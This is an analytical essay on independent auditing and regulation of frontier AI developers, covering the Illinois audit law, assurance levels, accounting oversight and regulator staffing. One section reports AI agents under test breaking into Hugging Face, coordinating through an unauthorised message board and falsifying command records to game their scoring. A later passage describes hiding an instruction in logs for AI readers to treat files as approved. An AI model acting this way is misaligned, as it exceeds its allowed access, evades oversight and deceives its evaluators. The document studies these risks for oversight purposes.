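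The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The operations counted include those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A fixed computing threshold is easy to apply, but a developer with efficient training methods might build a very capable model without reaching it.

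From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, each of these developers must hire an auditor every year. The audit covers compliance with the whole section of the Act on safety frameworks. The auditor therefore has to check whether the developer:

- published a framework covering the required subjects, and followed it
- reviewed the framework at least once a year and explained any material change
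- published a report on each new or substantially modified model, with a summary of its risk assessments
- sent the state its summaries of risks from internal use
- avoided materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance.

The audit report would probably record that the hypothetical developer broke its promise to repeat its hacking test after a material change. The auditor would not have to decide whether a 15% success rate was a safe limit. But the report must assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. That assessment could reasonably cover a chief risk officer who approves a release without being told which checkpoint it contains.

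The Act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on site and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets, but if an auditor cannot keep notes, nobody can later check how it reached its conclusions.

The qualifications for auditors are modest. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result.

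Illinois has kept most of the old arrangement rather than adopting the system that worked in Gujarat. The developer chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year. No state body approves auditors or repeats their work. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has no agreed standards of this kind yet.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The rules on what it may redact are essentially the same as California's. Under the Act, state officials who ask to see the report also get a redacted copy. Another clause exempts any unredacted report held by the state from public records requests, so the Illinois General Assembly apparently expected officials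 to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation.

The published report must name the audit staff, describe their method and the kinds of information they used, and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. These details would let outsiders notice a superficial audit, such as one based only on a few interviews and the company website. The Act lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law requires independent audits that are at least as strict.

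### Levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could mean a week of testing or several years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What may escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Undisclosed systems, and gaps between documents and practice |
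| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs, release decisions, records of computing use, staff in several departments | Problems in records outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, internal messages about safety, any process the auditor wants to examine | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
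| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections of hardware and visits at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for how it works. At level 2, the auditor reruns some of the company's evaluations and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. A level 2 auditor should have noticed that the hypothetical developer tested checkpoint 41 but released checkpoint 43.

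Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. Level 4 is meant for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

The proposal would have auditors examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can give a false impression of the rest. A developer might have a well-protected public chatbot and an internal agent with far more access to the company's computers. Conclusions also go out of date when the company changes a model, a filter or a tool. An Illinois audit completed in January may reveal little about a model released in March. Each report would therefore state the conditions under which its conclusions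 hold, and would lapse when those conditions change.

To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard contracts, which would make it harder for a developer to shop around for lenient terms. From level 3 up, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The Illinois Act does not require waiting periods or standard contracts, and it does not specify how deep an audit must go beyond what is needed to judge compliance.

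### Inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

Outside examiners have already worked inside two leading developers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let in two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They described their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

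The three spent six days at OpenAI and spoke to nine of its researchers. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the three concluded that roughly 1,200 agents used the board to communicate and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

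OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators found gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. To check whether the final collection was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. An examiner needs this kind of check when the company has chosen the records.

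In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of a command, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the scoring program. The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse most of it, although about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on that model. They acknowledged that the model made mistakes and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. An auditor with more time could have repeated part of the analysis with another company's model.

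The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions with them, and could redact non-public information from their report. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but Wijk and colleagues confirm that almost all their data came from July.

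They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI has disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. A process auditor would want to know who noticed, whom they told, and why the July tests went ahead. The agreed questions covered none of this, so the investigation explains the agents' actions much better than the company's.

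About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An audit limited to products on sale would not have covered that model, which supports the argument for examining the whole company.

### Inside Anthropic

METR had more time at Anthropic. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR again took no payment.

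The team tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, a reasonable concern that also serves its commercial interests. Readers know how much is missing only because METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published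 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

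The public sentence was close to the company's best estimate, so it would be unfair to call it false. But the factor of two mattered because Anthropic used it as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Only someone who could read both versions could have noticed the difference. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have to make similar comparisons, because the law they check compliance with prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

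METR has shown that it will criticise a company it depends on for access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards, which is encouraging, but this depended on the company's goodwill, and a less confident developer might have found another evaluator.

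Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra points out that developers rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor's verdict on that risk would therefore be a private opinion based on secret evidence. Cotra would rather have companies publish more of the evidence so that researchers can develop standards.

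This is a good reason to distrust an audit that ends with a general statement that a model is safe. It is a weaker reason to distrust narrower checks, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or whether its public and private reports agree.

### How the accounting overseer inspects auditors

After Enron, Congress let companies continue to hire and pay their own auditors, but in 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors. The same law barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and required the lead partner to rotate off after five years. Directors who are independent of management choose the auditor. The PCAOB's money comes mainly from fees on listed companies and brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members.

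The board inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Its inspectors review some of a firm's audits, most chosen because they look risky and the rest at random. They read the auditor's working papers, question the staff, and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, but they don't redo the audit. They also examine how the firm trains and supervises its people.

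The public part of the report lists the audits that fell short. The board publishes its criticisms of the firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix them within a year, which gives the firm a strong incentive to act. The board can also fine auditors or bar them from auditing.

In 2024 inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest American firms, the figure was 20%. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the rate among ordinary audits is lower, and a badly supported opinion may still be correct. Even so, these figures suggest that an auditor's signature is weak evidence unless someone checks the work behind it.

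An AI overseer could work similarly. In the hypothetical hacking case, its inspectors would check the auditor's file to see whether the auditor had read the raw logs and compared the fingerprints of the tested and released models. If the file contained only the company's summary, the inspectors could record a deficiency without repeating the attacks. The overseer would need the right to read that file, and auditors would have to be allowed to keep notes. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, whose standards the government would approve and which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

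An overseer's own staff can leak its plans. Between 2015 and 2017, people inside the board helped staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtain confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect. The KPMG staff used the lists to improve the files before the inspections, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A similar leak seems quite likely in frontier AI, a small field where auditors, developers and officials often know each other, unless there are waiting periods between jobs.

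### Malta's approved systems auditors

Malta tried approving auditors specifically for software. In 2018 it created the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which could certify blockchain products and later AI systems. To get a certificate, a company had to hire a systems auditor from the authority's approved list. The auditor checked the system against the authority's requirements, including those on security and processing integrity. One type of audit covered the design at a single point in time, and another covered how the controls worked over a period. The company also had to keep a "forensic node", a running record of the system's behaviour that investigators could use later.

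Certification was voluntary, and very few companies seem to have obtained it. A company had to pay for the audit and the extra record-keeping, and could sell most products without the certificate. The authority later added a programme that takes smaller companies through the requirements in stages.

So Malta had approved auditors but few customers for them. In 2028, Illinois law will guarantee auditors some very large customers without anyone having approved the auditors.

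### Dividing the work between public and private examiners

*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Merlin Stein and four co-authors, draws on nine American auditing regimes to decide which examinations should be done by public bodies and which by private ones. In three steps, it considers how much harm the technology could do, how sensitive the auditor's information would be, and how costly it is to verify the company's claims. The greater these are, the stronger the case for a public body doing the work itself.

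Stein and co-authors conclude that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical evaluations that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could test models from the outside and examine governance and security, where other industries have long experience. In the hacking example, government staff would use the model without its filters to attack the simulated network, while a private firm would check who approved the release. The public body might need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU.

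The main objection is that the two halves depend on each other. The private firm might find a valid signature, and the government team might get a worrying test result, without either noticing that the signature was for a different checkpoint. This is partly how the FAA lost track of MCAS. A lead examiner with access to both sets of evidence would reduce this risk.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a much larger role for private bodies. Governments would set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these firms. They would write detailed rules, examine developers and compete to find better methods. Governments would check the firms' results and could withdraw their licences.

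This would let rules change faster than a legislature or agency could change them. But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers choose and pay, gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring results. That might work for self-driving cars, where the government can count crashes per million miles. For a catastrophe that has never happened, it would have no results to count, and a lax regulator could look as good as a strict one for years.

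How the government pays the regulators also matters. Paolo Bova and two co-authors modelled such a market mathematically in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They found that a bonus for catching unsafe behaviour could easily fail, because developers would adapt to how hard the regulators were looking, and the regulators would then have little reason to improve their methods. They recommend paying the regulators regularly and withholding the money from any that miss something they should have caught. To do that, the government would need its own staff who could find what the private regulators had missed.

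## The regulator's own staff: skills, numbers and pay

New York City already relies on private auditors, with a public agency to check them. Under its Local Law 144, an employer that uses software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor works out how often the software selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

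In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called two years of this enforcement "ineffective". According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

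Some of the 17 may not be real violations. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to investigate all of them. But even if half are not real violations, the department missed most of the problems in documents that companies had to publish.

The department cited limited resources, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because it had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. The Comptroller's staff found the problems without examining anyone's model or source code. They seem to have relied mainly on knowing what a proper bias audit should contain and checking whether it was there.

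The department also received few complaints. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls were misdirected, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The department has since accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will consult the technology office, interview companies and watch demonstrations of their software, but it refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about.

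### The skills an examining team needs

Checking a bias audit is simple compared with examining a frontier developer. The table shows what each skill is for, with examples from the invented examination of the hacking test, and whether the regulator could share the skill with another agency or hire it from outside.

| Skill | Task in the examination | Can the regulator borrow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software safety assessment | Follow a risk through to the release decision and judge whether the evidence supports it | No |
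| Machine-learning engineering | Work out how checkpoint 43 differs from checkpoint 41 and whether the extra training could have changed its abilities | Partly: keep generalists, hire specialists |
| Data and training infrastructure | Find the job records that reveal missing test runs; check that data filters ran | Yes |
| Security | Check who could copy the weights or alter the logs; protect what the examiners collect | Yes, from a cybersecurity agency |
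| Evaluation design | Decide how to count the 60 crashes, how many attempts are enough and whether the model recognised the test | No |
| Human factors | Find out why the chief risk officer did not know which checkpoint the company was releasing | Yes |
| Forensic log analysis | Compare dates and recover deleted entries | Yes, from police or competition authorities |
| Interviewing | Question engineers separately without suggesting the answers | Partly: other agencies can train the examiners |
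| Law | Write document requests, handle privileged papers and word findings that survive an appeal | Partly: outside lawyers can help in court |

One person can have several of these skills, so a team of five could cover all nine. A forensic analyst with no experience of AI companies could still be useful within days, because deleted files and altered dates look much the same anywhere. Experts in evaluation design are harder to borrow, because most work for developers or for the few organisations that test models with developers' permission. A borrowed expert might therefore be judging a colleague's test.

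Permanent staff also have to interpret the results. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that recognises objects with 99% accuracy. This may be good enough for a security camera, but not for a self-driving car that has to detect pedestrians. An outside engineer can measure the accuracy, but the regulator has to decide whether it is high enough and defend that decision to the company.

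The right mix of technical specialists and generalists depends on what the regulator does itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) found that technical specialists make up more than 70% of the FDA's auditing teams, which assess complex products directly. They think a regulator that mainly oversees private auditors can rely more on generalists. New York's experience suggests that those generalists still need someone with technical expertise to consult and a rule for when to do so.

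### How many people regulators have

The EU has the strongest legal powers over frontier developers, and the unit that uses them has roughly 40 people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number at 36 a few days before the powers took effect in August. Earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the unit had about 40 people and that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement.

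The EU's AI Office is growing. About six months before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, it had about 85 staff, some 30 of them working on the AI Act, and Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for more than 200. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* later reported plans to hire 53 more people, partly to centralise enforcement. On 31 July 2026 the Associated Press reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026), though the figures above may already include some of them. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the enforcement team from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item.

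Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has more experts than the EU AI Office but less power, because no British law yet gives it an equivalent of the AI Act to enforce. It employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them in technical jobs, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The American centre, CAISI, is in a similar position, though its staff could advise an examining team on evaluation design.

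New York State's DIGIT office begins enforcing the RAISE Act in January 2027, but it made its first full-time hire only in September 2026. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company. A compliance lawyer is a sensible first choice for an office that has to register developers and read their frameworks. But when a developer reports a critical safety incident, DIGIT will need someone who can judge whether the technical explanation makes sense.

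The national authorities that will supervise most high-risk AI systems in the EU are probably the least prepared. Landa-Oregi and colleagues work at a research institute in Luxembourg that helps companies assess AI systems. They studied regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops or tests an AI system under an authority's supervision. They write that national authorities have "limited to no technical expertise in AI assessment", depending on the country. This is their impression from working in the field, and they did not survey all 27 countries.

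By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU governments had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point for market surveillance. This figure comes from a European Parliament briefing cited in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives the other governments more time to hire staff.

### Pay and other obstacles

The EU's AI Office has advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, and its staff pay little tax. Transformer reports that technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. An engineer who left such a company for the AI Office could therefore lose 90% of their pay. A regulator can still recruit people who want to do public work or dislike how the companies behave, but it will struggle to fill a whole department with them.

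Regulators in other technical industries can match private-sector pay more easily. Stein and colleagues collected average salaries from two job websites in 2024 to compare how specialised skills were across industries. An aircraft engineer earned about $113,000 to $128,000, and a deep-learning engineer about $150,000 to $182,000. These are averages across all employers, so the deep-learning figure greatly understates what a frontier developer would offer.

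Money is only one of the AI Office's staffing problems in Brussels. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. In autumn 2025 the office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser post had closed the previous December. At least two of its staff left for the British institute that year.

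The institute can recruit people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs and pay more than the civil service normally does. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. It has attracted senior people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so a government can compete for at least some people at that level.

### How many examiners it would take

The following estimate is illustrative. Suppose a regulator supervises eight frontier developers and examines each twice a year, and that each examination takes five people six weeks, including preparation and the report:

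8 developers × 2 examinations × 5 people × 6 weeks = 480 person-weeks

If an examiner works 44 weeks a year, the regulator needs about 11 full-time examiners. That number leaves no time for following up findings, investigating incidents, training or writing guidance. If those duties take half of each examiner's time, the regulator needs about 22.

Thirty person-weeks per examination seems realistic but not generous. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took about 28 person-weeks and concentrated on one question. The inspection of Darlington's shutdown software took 35 person-years, which would occupy eleven examiners for more than three years. A regulator of that size could check whether developers kept their promises, but not review every line of important code.

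Incidents would soon disrupt the schedule. The AI Office now has separate channels for public complaints, complaints from companies that build on other firms' models, and whistleblower reports. Staff have to read every submission and decide which are urgent. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

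Stein and colleagues arrived at much larger numbers. They counted the staff who carry out or oversee audits at several American regulators, divided each count by the industry's revenue, and multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the revenue of advanced AI in the United States.

| Regulated activity | Audit staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Scaled to advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
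| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | 67 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aircraft | 1,822 | 29 | 600 to 900 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.5 | 100 to 200 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 |

Their estimate that a public body might need hundreds of staff rests partly on this comparison. They also assume that advanced AI remains risky and that a few companies dominate it. They call the figures rough and acknowledge that an industry's revenue may not match its need for audits. If AI companies' revenue quadrupled, this method would require four times as many examiners, even if the number of developers stayed the same.

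The figure for aircraft also depends heavily on which staff it includes. About 1,370 of the 1,822 staff belong to the FAA's Flight Standards service, whose work includes inspecting airlines. Only about 450 work on approving aircraft designs and overseeing manufacturers, which is closer to examining an AI developer. With those 450 alone, the same calculation gives about 180 people for AI instead of 600 to 900. Even the 450 is partly a guess, because Stein and colleagues assumed that the FAA's certification staff divide their time equally among six tasks.

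Their other estimate, built up from individual tasks, is more useful because it separates reading records from testing models. For one new model or major update, they expected each part of a review of the developer's quality and risk management to take one to three people a few weeks. The parts total 5 to 38 person-weeks, which is consistent with the 30 in the illustrative example. But if the risks are high, they expected expert attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model to require 10 to 100 people for a month. Tests of the model's dangerous tendencies, studies of how people use it and studies of its wider effects would each require the same number.

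A regulator could therefore examine engineering practice with a few dozen people, and would need hundreds only if it also did most of the testing. These estimates date from early 2024. Developers and testers have since automated much of the work, but the number of dangerous abilities to test for has grown. The EU's unit of about 40 looks large enough for a modest programme of process audits if its staff can spend most of their time on them. At present they also have to handle information requests, incidents and the Code of Practice.

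### Finding and keeping examiners

Higher pay would add little to the total cost of regulation, even if the raise for each examiner were large. Suppose the regulator paid its eleven examiners $350,000 a year instead of $120,000. The extra cost would be about $2.5 million a year, or $316,000 for each of the eight developers, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The best engineers could still earn far more at a developer, but the gap would be easier to accept. The main drawback might be resentment among other officials, some of whom would earn a third as much as the examiners they work beside.

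American bank supervision offers a precedent. Congress has let the main bank regulators set salaries outside the normal civil service scale since 1989, and the OCC funds its work with fees from the banks it supervises. Stein and colleagues recommend funding AI auditing through a mixture of public money and industry fees. A law should set the fees by a fixed formula. If the regulator had to negotiate them with each developer, a company could use the negotiation to punish the regulator for a hard examination.

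Secondments, in which an employer lends someone to the regulator for a year or so, bring in current knowledge at little cost. But because the person will return to their employer, an engineer on loan from one laboratory should not read a rival's training records, nor should they examine their own laboratory. Developers' staff could teach examiners how training systems work, while universities and other regulators lend people to carry out the examinations. Even then, the regulator loses some knowledge of a company whenever a secondment ends, so it shouldn't fill its senior posts this way.

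Small authorities will need to share experts, since each of the 27 member states might need a specialist in training infrastructure only twice a year. Under Article 69 of the AI Act, member states can call on the EU's scientific panel for help with enforcement, and may have to pay a fee. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms, with contracts agreed in advance so that the regulator can appoint them quickly. They also recommend security clearances for people who get deep access to very capable models, and these would need to be in place before an emergency.

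The technology office in New York was a shared source of expertise, but the department did not consult it. A rule could prevent this by requiring a specialist's signature before the regulator closes certain cases, such as any in which it accepts a developer's evaluation of a severe risk.

Rules on leaving to work for a developer are harder to get right. An examiner who hopes to join a developer next year may avoid upsetting it. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have recently supervised, and AI regulators could adopt the same rule. A longer ban covering the whole industry would deter the engineers the regulator wants, since by joining they would give up their next job as well as their current salary. The regulator could pay people during the waiting period. At a salary of $350,000 a year, six months' pay would cost $175,000 for each departure, which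 is probably worth paying for someone who knows the weaknesses in several companies' security.

Movement from developers to the regulator is mostly useful, because people who have worked at a developer know where its staff keep the candid records. They should sell their shares before joining and not examine their old employer for a while. But in a team of only eleven examiners, excluding two from the examination of the developer they both came from could leave it without the team's best evaluation designer. This is another reason to hire more people than the simple calculation requires.

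### How far AI tools can read the record

AI could save examiners a great deal of time, as it did for the three outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents. A regulator would have to decide how far to trust the AI's findings.

The AIReg-Bench study offers some evidence on legal judgements, based on fictional documentation. Marino and colleagues covered eight uses of AI, including credit scoring, exam supervision and emergency dispatch, and five articles of the AI Act, on risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. They had a model write the excerpts, instructing it to aim for compliance in a third of them and to build violations into the rest. Three legal readers judged each excerpt's plausibility and rated how likely it was to comply, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Ten models received the same text and nearly the same instructions.

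Marino and colleagues compared each model's ratings with the median of the three human ratings. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.863, GPT-5 scored 0.849 and the weakest model, o3 mini, scored 0.624. The best models had an average error of a little under half a point.

Several models were too lenient. o3 mini rated 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. Leniency is the worse error for a regulator, because an examiner will usually check an alleged violation but may never look at a file that the tool has passed. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient, but its ratings became less accurate by their other measures.

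The experts also disagreed with one another, scoring only 0.651 for agreement on a similar scale. For one excerpt about credit scoring, two of them gave the highest rating and the third gave the lowest. The figures for models and people are not directly comparable, because the median of three people's ratings is steadier than any one person's. But they show that the test could measure little beyond how closely a model follows a typical lawyer, and there were no court rulings or finished standards to settle who was right.

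All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much more capable and would probably score higher, although the experts' disagreement limits how much a higher score would mean. A larger limitation is that the task contained only a few pages of documentation. The models did not have to find a missing test run, compare a report with a log or notice that an engineer had avoided a question. Marino and colleagues learned from interviews with compliance specialists that, in practice, an assessment often involves a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and regulators.

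AI tools are likely to be most useful for searching large numbers of records and flagging suspicious ones for a person to check. Suppose a developer has 10,000 test records, of which 50 are defective, and a tool flags 90% of the defective records and 2% of the sound ones. The examiner then has 244 records to check, of which 45 are defective. At 15 minutes per record, checking these takes 61 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for all 10,000.

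The tool would still miss five defective records, and they might all be of the same kind. A random sample of the unflagged records would be unlikely to reveal this, because so few of them are defective. The examiner could instead plant, say, 20 copies with one kind of fault among the records and see how many the tool catches. If it misses six, the examiner knows not to rely on it for that kind of fault.

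Developers might also adjust their documentation to get a favourable result from a model, as Marino and colleagues warn. The simplest way would be to use phrases that models tend to score highly. A dishonest developer could go further and hide an instruction in a log file for any AI reader to treat the file as approved. An examiner can reduce this risk by running several different models and by checking important conclusions against the raw data.

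Dependence on the developers would be harder to avoid, because the companies under examination make the best tools. A regulator that used one company's model to read a rival's files would have to keep those files from the first company. It would also depend on a supplier that could change the model, raise the price or withdraw access during a dispute. The regulator could solve most of these problems by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but such a model would usually be less capable than the best commercial ones.

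Examiners who see only what a tool flags may also lose the ability to notice when the tool is wrong. New staff learn what an honest but untidy test record looks like by reading hundreds of them. In every examination, a regulator could have its examiners read a random sample of raw records before they see the tool's results, which would maintain their skills and give them an independent check on the tool.

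## Does good documented practice make a safer product?

Suppose an examiner reads a frontier developer's whole record and finds that its staff followed every stated procedure. To conclude from this that the model is acceptably safe, the regulator would need the record to be reliable evidence about that particular model. Showing that careful companies have fewer accidents on average would not be enough.

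There is fairly good evidence that good documented practice makes products safer on average in some industries, but nobody has measured this effect in frontier AI. The FDA assumed the effect in its precertification pilot, which was too small to test it. There is much weaker evidence that a good record proves a particular product is safe.

### The safety record of aircraft software

DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, probably has the best record of any process standard for software. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) reported that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to a software error. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) reported the same for accidents that destroyed the aircraft. Both papers predate the two 737 MAX crashes, in which the software did what its requirements specified. The record still stands only if a dangerous requirement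 doesn't count as a software error.

Neither of them can fully explain the record. Daniels notes that 22 years after the standard came out, there was still no public experimental data on how well it works. Companies don't publish their internal data, so outsiders mostly learn about a project when something goes wrong.

Part of the puzzle is mathematical. Aviation authorities expect each kind of catastrophic failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, but the objectives of DO-178B concern whether the software is correct. It isn't obvious why more checks for correctness should produce any particular failure rate. Rushby's answer, which develops earlier work by other researchers, is to treat software as either perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure, or imperfect:

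P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and typically ask for tests showing that its chance of failing is below 1 in 1,000. Aviation authorities in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely on the development process to make imperfection very unlikely. If the absence of crashes showed a failure rate below one in a billion hours, the chance that Level A software is imperfect would have to be about one in a billion too.

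Rushby doubts that the standard achieves this. Software played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several lesser incidents, which suggests a failure rate of one in 10 million hours or worse. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft heavily, and those tests alone might keep the second factor below 1 in 1,000. On these rough figures, DO-178B may reduce the chance of imperfection only to about 1 in 10,000. That would still be a real achievement, but much of the low failure rate would be due to the tests.

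The aviation industry itself may also deserve some of the credit. Investigators study every accident and incident, and later standards reflect what they learn. Passenger aircraft resemble one another and change slowly, and most of the few companies that build their systems have long experience. Frontier AI products, by contrast, change every few months, and nobody investigates every incident. *Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 report by the US National Research Council, suggests that much of the benefit of DO-178B might come from the safety culture that its strict rules encourage.

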